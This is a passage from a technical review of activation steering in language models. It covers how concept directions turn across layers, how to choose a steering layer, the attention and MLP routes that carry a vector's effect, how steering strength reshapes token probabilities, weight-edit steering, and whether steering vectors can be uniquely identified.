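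The hypothesis fails for some concepts that networks do encode linearly, such as truth. Suppose the raw input is the list of token vectors in a sentence. Subtracting "Paris is in Italy" from "Paris is in France" leaves the vector for "France" minus the vector for "Italy", while subtracting "Rome is in France" from "Rome is in Italy" leaves the opposite. Truth therefore has no consistent direction in these inputs. No chain of matrices could produce one, because any linear score would have the same total for the two true sentences as for the two false ones. Yet Ravfogel and colleagues separated true from false sentences linearly in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B, so the network must have computed that direction with nonlinear steps.

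Images raise a similar problem. Adding a dog to the left half of a picture changes different pixels than adding one to the right half, so the two changes are perpendicular.

Tian and colleagues argue that the theory extends to residual connections, but concede that their analysis doesn't cover attention, because attention mixes tokens as well as transforming each one. They also say that the hypothesis needs further testing and a firmer theoretical basis. The theorem is a one-way implication from the input to deeper layers, so finding linear concept directions in a deep layer wouldn't confirm that they were already in the input.

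Their measurements come from the vision-language model Idefics2-8B, as in the first paper. Activations had a cosine similarity above 0.875 with the direction that their layer stretches most, and a few singular values grew much more with depth than the rest. In an appendix, they describe the first result as alignment with the concept's direction, but they compared whole activations, and a large component shared across activations could produce the same alignment. At a similarity of 0.875, about a quarter of the activation's squared length lies in other directions, which could contain the entire concept.

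They also compared concept directions in adjacent layers, which tests more directly whether the directions persist. The similarity rose with depth and approached 0.95 in the final layers. Small turns can add up here too. After thirty steps with a similarity of 0.95 each, every one turning in a new direction, the similarity to the starting direction would be only 0.21.

### How far concept directions turn

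Concept directions can change greatly between more distant layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed difference-of-means directions for 17 concepts at every layer of 29 language models. Henry then divided each network into stretches of layers around the points where a concept is easiest to separate, about two per concept. The directions at the start and end of a concept's main stretch had an average similarity of 0.285, and in 15% of cases the similarity was below 0.1. Henry estimates that sampling error alone would leave a similarity of 0.970, so it can't account for the change.

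Henry argues that directions settle at the end of a stretch. But where this could be tested, the next single step still had an average similarity of 0.828, a turn of about 34 degrees. Reading a concept just after a stretch was more precise than reading it at the peak in 69% of cases, but the advantage disappeared in a comparison with other layers at similar depths. It therefore came from reading later, not from waiting until the direction had settled. (Henry is an independent researcher, and the August 2026 revision withdrew several claims from the first version, so the exact figures need confirmation.)

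Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, report a similar pattern in the middle layers of four chat models. They built steering vectors for risk-taking in nine ways. For most of these, vectors from two layers apart had a similarity of about 0.5, and vectors from eight layers apart were about as similar as random vectors. The exception was a vector averaged over replies the model wrote in a risk-seeking persona, which kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 over 14 to 16 layers. Averaging over many tokens may explain the difference, since most of the other vectors came from the last token of a prompt, but the researchers didn't test this.

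The similarities between vectors changed less from layer to layer than the vectors themselves did. At every depth studied, vectors that changed the model's choices in gambling games were nearly perpendicular to vectors that changed its answers to questionnaires. The kinds of methods used to produce two vectors explained 60% of the variation in their similarity, and depth explained less than 5% more. We would expect this if many directions turn together, as they would if successive layers represented much the same information in different coordinates.

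Concept directions seem to change more slowly later in the network. Panickssery and colleagues found that steering vectors from different layers of Llama 2 were less similar the farther apart the layers were, but that similarity declined more slowly in the second half of the model. They suggest that the representation converges once the model has extracted the abstract concept. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a larger model, directions for reading the model's preferences in layers 2–17 were nearly perpendicular to those in layers 29–59. Within layers 29–59, the directions had similarities of at least 0.5 with each other, and classifiers trained at one layer made good predictions at the others.

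Similarity can be low even when the original direction is still present. Suppose politeness shifts activations by (1, 0, 0) at one layer, and later layers respond by adding (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction extracted afterwards is (1, 1, 1), which has a similarity of only 0.58 with the original, even though none of the original shift has been removed. Henry's average of 0.285 could arise in the same way if the additions made the total shift 3.5 times as long as the original. Similarities near zero would require far more growth, so there the later layers have probably removed some of the original shift as well.

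### Using one layer's vector at another layer

Steering directly tests whether a vector taken from one layer works at others. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 chat model and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and worked even better at some earlier layers, but their effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They conclude that the vectors represent the behaviour in general, not just at layer 13.

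A simpler explanation for the earlier layers is that the residual stream carries the added vector forward. A vector added at layer 10 is still a term in the sum at layer 13, so the later layers receive it much as if it had been added there. It can work even if layer 10 represents the behaviour along a different direction. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) write the final activation of a steered model as the unsteered activation, plus the steering vector v scaled by a strength α, plus a remainder that contains the later layers' reactions. They prove that this remainder stays bounded however large α becomes, so later layers can cancel a weak steering vector but not an arbitrarily strong one.

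The effect may also be stronger at earlier layers because activations grow in magnitude with depth. If they grew by 5% per layer, for example, the layer-13 vector would be 28% larger relative to the activations at layer 8 than at layer 13. Gradual growth can't explain the sudden drop in effect near layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that by then the model has already used the information for further processing, so changing it no longer has the same effect.

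*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a second example of transfer to an earlier layer. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, but steering with them gave better results at layer 33. The paper attributes this to the fact that more layers remain to process the change, and acknowledges that choosing a layer for its good results could bias the experiments.

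Steering works if the layers after the intervention respond to the added vector in the intended way, so a concept's direction doesn't have to stay the same throughout the network. This explains how contrastive pairs can produce a useful vector at one layer even though the same pairs give a very different one eight layers later.

### Which layer to steer

The best layer differs between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used contrastive activation addition for seven behaviours, and tried several strengths at each candidate layer instead of a single one:

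| Model | Best layers | Share of the way through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 | 35–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 | 39–52% |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 | 42–48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 | 63–70% |

After choosing the final settings, Raj tested them on new questions. The vectors shifted the probability that an answer showed the behaviour by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same layers, had almost no effect on average, so not just any disturbance to the middle layers produces the behaviour.

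Raj also measured how steering one behaviour affects the others, with every vector scaled to 20% of the typical activation length at its layer. The average effect was 0.036 about 42% of the way through the network and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. Differences in activation length therefore don't fully explain the advantage of middle layers, although this experiment didn't measure the effect on the intended behaviour.

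The best layer for steering also depends on the concept. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which tests a modified kind of steering vector, found that the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. For toxicity, the best layers were 10, 20 and 21, respectively. Some of these choices may be unreliable, since even at the best layer the Qwen refusal vector moved 71% of cases the wrong way. *TopoSteer* (2026) found that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 15 improved performance and steering at early layers changed little, while steering at other layers made it perform worse than the unsteered model.

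Knowing the layer where a concept is easiest to read doesn't help much in choosing where to steer. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) used a single direction at each of a model's 28 layers to distinguish reasoning from memorisation. Even at the first layer, a randomly chosen example of one kind scored higher than one of the other kind 99% of the time. When accuracy is high at every layer, it can't identify the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, which used vectors scaled to the activation length at each layer, reports that the best layers for reading emotions differ from the best layers for steering them.

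A better guide to choosing a layer is how closely the activation differences within each contrastive pair agree in direction across pairs. Braun and colleagues had linked this agreement to steering success across datasets. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) measures it just before the model starts its reply and finds that layers with high agreement are more often good places to steer. The paper also warns that using the same layer for every concept can make steering look unreliable when another layer would have worked well.

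Steering probably works so often at middle layers because the model has computed the concept by then and the remaining layers can still use it. A concept like truth depends on several tokens together, so the model can't represent it until attention has combined them. Consistent with this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that strong steering favoured words more closely related to the intended concept at middle to late layers than at early ones. Turner's wedding vector already worked at the first layer of GPT-2-XL, possibly because single words can convey its topic and it therefore needs less processing.

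The latest layer at which steering works also depends on which tokens one steers, because adding a vector to a token has little effect once later layers no longer use that token. *Line of Sight* (2025) found that steering the image tokens of a vision-language model worked best in earlier layers, and that setting the image tokens' activations to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's answers.

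## How an added vector changes what the model says

Steering changes activations at one layer, but the model computes the logits for its next word many layers later. The added vector can affect those logits in several ways. It can stay in the residual stream until the output matrix multiplies it. It can pass through the attention values, which are the transformed activations that a head averages over tokens. It can change the attention weights, so that a head weights tokens differently. Or it can change the input to a later MLP, and so change that MLP's output.

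A small example shows how these routes combine. Suppose that a model is about to start its reply with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the activation has two entries, currently (0, −2). The logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" is half the first entry plus the second, so it is −2 and the model prefers "Sure". Now add the steering vector (1, 0) at every token, with α = 1, and ignore normalisation:

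- Through the residual stream, the first entry rises by 1, which raises the difference by 0.5.
- An attention head turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and adds it to the activation, undiluted because every token has moved equally. The difference rises by another 1.
- An MLP adds 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) to the second entry, where x is the first entry. Without steering x is 0 and the MLP adds nothing. With steering x is 1 and it adds 1.

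The difference is now +0.5, so the model is more likely to output "Sorry". The direct route contributed least, and most of the change came from later parts of the network reacting to the vector. The total effect also isn't proportional to steering strength. At α = 0.5 the MLP still adds nothing, so the difference rises by only 0.75 instead of 2.5.

### Which routes carry the effect

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) measured these routes for one behaviour, refusal, in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They computed the steering vector as the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then steered at every token, both towards and away from refusal.

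The researchers treated each model as a network of components, with a connection wherever one component's output feeds into another. They ran the same text through the model with and without steering, so any difference between the two runs came from the vector. At each position in the reply where the runs favoured different next tokens, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in those tokens' logits. They used gradients to approximate the contributions because testing every connection separately would have taken too long.

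To check the estimates, they steered the model but reset all except the highest-ranked connections to their unsteered values. About a tenth of the connections from the steering layer onwards were enough to recover 85% of the effect on the logits:

| Model | Connections | Needed for 85% of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

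The connections outside such a set recovered almost none of the effect on their own. Randomly chosen sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors by gradient descent. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the set found with one vector worked for the others. This fits the earlier suggestion that quite different vectors can steer equally well because they share the component the model uses.

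Almost none of the strongest connections affected the attention weights. Most led to attention values, MLPs or the output matrix. To test this on complete replies, the researchers removed one route at a time. For example, they froze the attention weights by running the model without steering at each step, storing the weights and using them in the steered run. With nothing removed, steering had the intended result on 80% to 100% of the test prompts. The table gives the drop in that share, in percentage points, over three models and two directions of steering:

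| What the researchers removed | Average drop | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| All changes in attention values | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLP inputs | 45.17 | 23–76 |

The drop in the first row is small, so the calculation for uniform shifts, which assumes fixed attention weights, is a reasonable approximation for refusal. The second row is larger than the third because the vector also changes attention values indirectly, by changing the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs.

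These drops aren't shares of a total, even though the first, third and fourth happen to add up to about 100. In the example with "Sorry" and "Sure", removing either the attention head's contribution or the MLP's leaves the difference at −0.5, which undoes the whole change of word, although neither contribution caused it alone.

The vector's direct contribution to a head's output points in the same direction for every prompt, because it depends only on the vector and the head's weights. Multiplying this contribution by the output matrix shows which words it favours. One head in Gemma 2 2B favoured "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Sometimes a head's contribution had a clear meaning even when the steering vector didn't. One trained vector directly favoured unrelated fragments, but several heads turned it into something related to refusal, much as the head in the example turned (1, 0)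 into (0, 1). Another head opposed the others by suppressing words related to harm. The researchers picked these words from the top 20 for each head, so the words illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

Cheng and colleagues steered only at the best layer of each model and didn't examine the MLPs closely. Refusal may also be unusually simple. Changes in attention weights could matter more for a behaviour that requires the model to look up different details in the prompt.

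### How steering strength changes word probabilities

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how the probability of each token changes with steering strength. Like Jiang and colleagues, they used a simplified model without layers, in which each context has its own freely adjustable activation. They also assumed perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match those in the data. The logit of a token z after a context c is then log p(z | c) plus a constant shared by all tokens.

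The steering vector is a difference of means. Because logits are linear in the activation, adding αv raises the logit of z by α times the difference between its average logit in the two groups of contexts. Apart from another shared constant, this equals αM(z), where

M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − average of log p(z | c) over contexts without it

The softmax ignores constants shared by all tokens, so the steered probability is

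p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Steering therefore multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

Suppose that three tokens have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and that M is 2, 1 and −1. At α = 1, the multipliers are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. The products are 0.74, 0.54 and 0.26, and dividing by their sum, 1.54, gives the third row of this table:

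| α | Token 1 (M = 2) | Token 2 (M = 1) | Token 3 (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.09 | <0.01 |

Token 2 becomes more likely at first, but falls from 0.35 to 0.21 between α = 1 and α = 2, even though it is more common in contexts with the concept. The reason is that token 1 grows faster. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities:

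rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

As steering gets stronger, probability moves to tokens with high M, so the average M rises. Here it starts at −0.3 and reaches 1 at α = 0.88, where the probability of token 2 peaks. As α increases, the probabilities of the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those of the tokens with the lowest M keep falling. Every other token's probability has a single peak, which may be at a negative α. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak at a larger α than those that don't.

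If tokens 1 and 2 both express the concept, their combined probability rises from 0.30 to 0.83 at α = 1 and 0.99 at α = 2. As α increases, the concept becomes more likely along a roughly S-shaped curve, but the model uses a narrower range of words to express it. This could be why strongly steered models repeat themselves.

The formula also gives the cost of weak steering. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the token that actually comes next, which is lower when the model predicts better. In a single context, a small α raises it by approximately

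½ × variance of M × α²

In the example the variance is 1.21, so the loss rises by about 0.006 at α = 0.1 and 0.024 at α = 0.2. Doubling a small steering strength quadruples the increase. The increase has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, where the loss curve is flat.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance. The simplified model is perfectly trained, so any change to its probabilities makes them worse. But performance here means cross-entropy, which measures how well the model predicts its training text, and a steered model can still be better at the task someone wants it for.

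### Where the predictions hold

A real transformer normalises the final activation before computing logits, which limits the effect of steering. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), and the steering vector is (1, 0). Rescaled to length 1, the activations are (0.60, 0.80) and (−0.37, 0.93). Adding the steering vector with strength α = 100 gives (103, 4) and (98, 5), which rescale to almost the same vector, (1.00, 0.04) and (1.00, 0.05). Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, whatever the prompt. Cross-entropy should therefore level off at high α.

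They tested their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. For each of twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics, they built a vector from 500 texts with the concept and 500 without it. Three predictions mostly held:

- **Individual words:** They followed the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most peaked and then declined, while a few kept rising.
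- **Concepts:** They generated 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at every strength, and another language model judged whether each reply expressed the concept. The share that did usually followed an S-shaped curve.
- **Cross-entropy:** On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around α = 0 and levelled off at high strengths in both directions.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever logits change linearly with α, the softmax makes the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, wherever the slopes come from. In a stricter test, M(z) predicted which tokens become most likely at high strength when the vector was added at the last layer, but generally not when it was added at intermediate layers. Layers after an intermediate one transform the vector and react to it, as the refusal experiments showed, and the simplified model leaves this out. For ordinary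 steering, the theory therefore predicts the shape of the probability curves better than it predicts which tokens become most likely.

The S-shaped curve for concepts also had exceptions. The curves were less regular when the researchers steered early layers, and less regular for lying than for joy. In some cases, punctuation became the most likely output over a range of steering strengths, which led to degenerate text. In others, the irregularity came from errors in the judge's scoring. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which produced an early rise followed by a dip. A more precise instruction to the judge removed most of this false rise.

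### Steering and examples in the prompt

A prompt can change a model's behaviour too. If it contains many answers written by a narcissist, for example, the model starts to answer like one, which is called in-context learning. Bigelow and colleagues describe both methods as changes in the model's belief that a concept, such as a persona, applies. Bayes' rule splits this belief into two terms:

log-odds of the concept = prior log-odds + evidence from the prompt

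The prior is the belief before any examples, and each example adds evidence. If a linear classifier can read these log-odds from the activation, steering shifts them in proportion to α whatever the prompt contains, so Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the prior. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier studies had found slower growth, so they use a power of N instead:

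log-odds = b + aα + cNᵏ

Here b is the prior log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, c sets the weight of the examples, and k is below 1. The researchers estimate all four from the model's answers.

Suppose that b = −4, a = 2, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the persona reaches a probability of 0.5 after 64 examples, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. With α = 1 this takes only 16 examples, and with α = −1 it takes 144. The effect of steering on the probability also depends on the number of examples. Raising α from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 0.02 to 0.12 with no examples, and from 0.12 to 0.50 with 16.

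The account makes three predictions. The probability of the persona should follow an S-shaped curve as Nᵏ increases, and steering should shift this curve left or right. At a fixed number of examples, the probability should also follow an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increases. Because the two effects add, the formula should predict how many examples are needed to reach the halfway point at each steering strength.

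Bigelow and colleagues tested this with up to 128 examples per prompt. Each persona came with 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. All three patterns appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, and the predicted and actual halfway points had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers found similar results when the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. They also tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

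These correlations show that the two effects are close to additive, but they are less impressive than they look. The left-out strengths probably lay mostly between strengths used in the fit, and a smooth curve with four adjustable numbers can predict such in-between values well. The formula also describes an average over many questions. Steering could raise the average log-odds smoothly while moving some answers the wrong way, as Braun and colleagues found in Llama 2. The formula would also fit whether or not the network does anything like Bayesian inference, since it is also an ordinary logistic regression on α and Nᵏ.

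The persona's answer was "Yes" to half the test questions and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only raised the logit of "Yes" would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. The layers after the intervention must therefore have combined the persona with the statement in each question to get the answer right. The simplified model behind exp(αM(z)) can't do this, because its vector changes the log-odds between "Yes" and "No" by the same amount for every question.

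The Bayesian account fails at high steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues limited their main analysis to the range where the probability keeps rising with α, which was −3 to 3 for three of the personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Steering typically worked only at one or a few layers. It had no clear effect in Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The researchers suggest that this model may encode the belief non-linearly, that it may not represent the concept at all, or that their vectors were poor.

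### Why strong steering degrades text

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies the two effects separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

To find where an activation holds information about a concept, they first trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the original activations, from activations rescaled to length 1, and from length alone. Rescaling barely changed accuracy, while the classifiers that used only length did little better than guessing. The information is therefore in the activation's direction, so the concept's presence can be measured by the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept direction, a measure that doesn't depend on length.

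A given α changes this similarity less when the activation is longer, as with the rescaling described earlier. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models, so the effect of a fixed α should vary more in Gemma.

To avoid this, some methods rotate each activation to a chosen similarity and keep its length fixed. But a rotation at constant length shrinks everything else in the activation. The table shows three ways to give an activation of length 10, at first perpendicular to the concept direction, a similarity of 0.7:

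| Method | Part along the concept direction | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, keep the length | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotate, lengthen by 20% | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Add a vector | 9.8 | 10.0 | 14 |

Aparin and Gaintseva compared the first two methods at lengths from 90% to 120% of the original. They measured perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy, on Wikipedia passages. At a similarity of 0.7, a length of 120% gave the lowest perplexity in every test. The extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed how strongly the concept appeared in the output. The best length may be greater than 120%, since that was the largest value they tried.

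They suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the concept. But lengthening the activation doesn't change the ratio of the concept to everything else, which is about 1 to 1 in every row of the table. Later layers also normalise the activation before processing it, so their outputs at that token don't depend directly on its length. Alternatively, the activation's unusual direction may cause these layers to produce poor outputs, which do less damage when added to a longer activation. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

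In either case, a large α makes the prompt a small part of what later layers receive, so steering erases the differences between prompts, as it did for (3, 4) and (−2, 5). Even before α is that large, probability concentrates on a few words. The model then adds each chosen word to its input, so one stray punctuation mark can make another more likely.

Vogels and colleagues therefore choose the largest α that keeps each activation within the normal range for text that shows the behaviour. An activation is within this range if its distance from the average, scaled by how much activations vary in each direction, is within a cutoff that includes 95% of the examples. In the politeness example from the first section, suppose the cutoff corresponds to a score of 7. The impolite activation (2, 0) scores 1.6, so it gets α = 5.4, while the polite activation (5, 4) scores 6.4 and gets only 0.6.

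Averaged over seven datasets, this method steered all six models tested more successfully than a fixed strength of 1 or 1.5 did. In Gemma 2 2B, it scored 0.70 on the paper's index of steering success, compared with 0.39 at strength 1. The method also selects which layers to steer, so adapting α may not account for the whole improvement.

How much steering a model tolerates also depends on the direction. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that text from Qwen2.5 7B became incoherent sooner and more abruptly when researchers amplified a persona than when they suppressed it to get neutral replies. This may be because the model's activations are already close to neutral, so pushing them towards an extreme persona takes them out of their normal range sooner.

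### Weight edits as steering that depends on the input

Instead of adding a vector, one can change the model's weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and that an edit changes W to W + ΔW. The output becomes

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

The edit thus adds the vector ΔWx, which depends on the input. Ordinary steering, by contrast, amounts to editing a bias term.

The simplest kind of edit to a weight matrix has the form ΔW = uwᵀ. For an input activation x, it adds (wᵀx)u to the output, so the steering strength for u is x's score along w. With the politeness direction v = (0.8, 0.6), the edit ΔW = −0.5vvᵀ adds −0.8v for the impolite activation (2, 0) and −3.2v for the polite activation (5, 4). The edit therefore reduces politeness more for activations that are more polite.

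Edits can also handle a concept whose direction changes with context. In an earlier example, a behaviour corresponded to a shift of (2, 1) in some contexts and (−2, 1) in others, and a constant vector moved a third of the answers the wrong way. Suppose one entry of the input is +1 in the first kind of context and −1 in the second. If an edit multiplies this entry by (2, 0) and a bias adds (0, 1), the shift is correct in both.

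*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, builds a weight edit from two small fine-tuning runs, one that induces a behaviour and one that induces its opposite, by subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Adding the result to the model's weights changed traits such as sycophancy, and the change often generalised further than it did with activation steering. This may be because the effect of a weight edit varies with the input, although the two methods also differ in how they are trained and how much of the network they change.

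## What successful steering shows about the model's concepts

If adding a vector makes a model's answers more honest, this shows only that the later layers turn the vector into more honest answers on the prompts tested. To conclude that the vector is how the model represents honesty, we would also need evidence that the model's own activations shift along the vector when honesty changes in ordinary text, and that the later layers respond to that shift as a change in honesty and nothing else.

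### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that one can't work back from a vector's effect to a unique direction. For small steering strengths, the effect on the logits is roughly linear:

logits with steering ≈ logits without steering + αJv

Here J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that gives the rate at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. Suppose that some vector n leaves all the logits unchanged, so that Jn = 0. Then

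J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

The vector v therefore has the same effect as v plus any multiple of n. The set of all such n is the null space of J.

For example, take activations with three entries and a vocabulary of two tokens. The first logit is entry 1 plus entry 3, and the second is entry 2 plus entry 3. Adding n = (1, 1, −1) to the activations changes neither logit. Adding the steering vector v = (1, 0, 0) raises the first logit by 1 and does not change the second. The vector v − n = (0, −1, 1) has the same effect on the logits but is perpendicular to v. The vector v − 3n = (−2, −3, 3) also has the same effect, although its cosine similarity with v is −0.43.

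In a real model, J differs from prompt to prompt, so n would have to lie in the null space of J for every prompt of interest. J also has many more rows than columns, so it may have no exact null space. The argument still works approximately if the logits barely change along some directions.

The ambiguity also arises only when we consider outputs alone. If contrastive pairs shift the activations by (1, 0, 0), that is a reason to prefer this vector to the other two. But the average shift may include a component that is unrelated to the concept and that later layers ignore. We therefore need evidence of both how activations shift in ordinary text and which shifts the later layers use.

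### Tests with perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They built difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, each from 50 contrastive pairs. On 100 new prompts, they compared steering with each vector v and with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length 1. Classifiers scored how strongly each reply showed the trait. Cohen's d, the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. By convention, values below 0.2 are negligible.

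This is weaker support than it seems, because the steering vectors themselves weren't scaled to length 1. If v has length 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 gives a vector whose cosine similarity with v is still 0.98. We would expect vectors this similar to have similar effects, whether or not there is a null space.

In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector as long as v and measured the logits directly. The logits wouldn't have changed if the added vector had been in the null space, but they moved 54% to 105% as much as they had when v was added. As simple geometry predicts, replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more, a result Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise. If v has length L, adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves it by L, while replacing it with a random, nearly perpendicular vector moves it by about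 √2 × L. If the logits responded equally to all directions, the ratio of the first change in the logits to the second would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, which gives no sign that the later layers ignore most perpendicular directions. For Llama they were 0.47 to 0.68, so its logits may respond less to those directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama, they counted about 60 directions with noticeable variation, out of 4,096. However, 200 activations can't vary in more than 199 directions around their mean. Later layers may also respond strongly to a direction in which activations rarely vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't shown that the directions with little variation are the same as those in the null space.

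Two other results are hard to interpret. For sentiment in Llama, the difference of means and a principal component had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet d was only 0.19. The vectors may be equivalent, like v and (−2, −3, 3) in the example, or neither may have changed sentiment much. Comparing the replies steered by each vector with unsteered replies would distinguish these cases. In a test across different kinds of prompts, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but d divides by the spread of the scores, so added noise should normally lower it.

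Vectors that researchers found separately are better evidence that different directions can produce the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues got similar average steering from vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner's forum post, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, describes more than 800 perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code.

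By Pythagoras's theorem, 800 perpendicular vectors of length 1 can't all have a component longer than 1/√800, or 0.035, along the same direction. So either those vectors all work through one shared direction and a component that small is enough at the strengths used, or they produce code in different ways. In both cases, one vector's success is no reason to single it out as the model's representation of writing code.

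### One vector with several effects

The same vector can also have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tests two ideas from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The first is that a concept's intensity corresponds to how far the activation lies along its direction, and the second is that the sum of two concept directions represents the concepts combined. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers for four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that steer for different tasks, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

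Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. Training adjusts the vector to raise the probability of example replies that show the target behaviour. In the negative-sentiment task, for example, one prompt asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. The objective also includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Such penalties usually discourage unnecessary changes to the model's predictions. The procedure does not require the vector to resemble any shift in activations that the model produces on ordinary text.

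Hewitt concludes that the network processes activation directions in a highly non-linear way. MLPs could do this, since they can respond to a vector at some strengths and not at others. But the softmax competition described earlier could produce similar patterns even if every logit changed linearly. Suppose that four replies have these logits:

| Steering strength | Reply A: α − 1 | Reply B: 2α − 4 | Reply C: 3α − 9 | Reply D: 4α − 16 |
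|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **1** | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| 4 | 3 | **4** | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 12 | 15 | **16** |

Every logit rises along a straight line, yet a different reply is most likely at each strength.

The result for sums can arise in the same way. Suppose that one vector changes the logits of three equally likely replies by (9, −6, 6) and another changes them by (−6, 9, 6). The first vector makes the first reply about 20 times as likely as the next most likely reply, and the second vector does the same for the second reply. Their sum changes the logits by (3, 3, 12), which makes the third reply the most likely. Real replies contain many words, so these examples don't fully explain Hewitt's results. Measuring the logits at many strengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

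Whichever explanation is right, someone who had tried Hewitt's first vector at only one strength would have named it after one of its four tasks. The experiments also show that a vector that steers well for one task can have effects on other tasks that appear only at a different strength or when it is combined with another vector.

One objection is that trained vectors are unnatural, so their effects reveal little about the concepts a model normally uses. A difference of means at least comes from activations the model produced while processing real text. Adding it to the average activation for negative examples gives the average for positive examples. According to Hewitt, Africa's post *Some Intuitions on Steering Vectors* (2026) defends the difference of means partly because it is natural.

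Hewitt sees some merit in this intuition but rejects the distinction. In his view, averages of high-dimensional activations are strange objects too, and adding one doesn't necessarily produce a natural activation. The overshoot in the politeness example illustrates this. He also points out that trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He argues that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it in a way that avoids his counterexamples.

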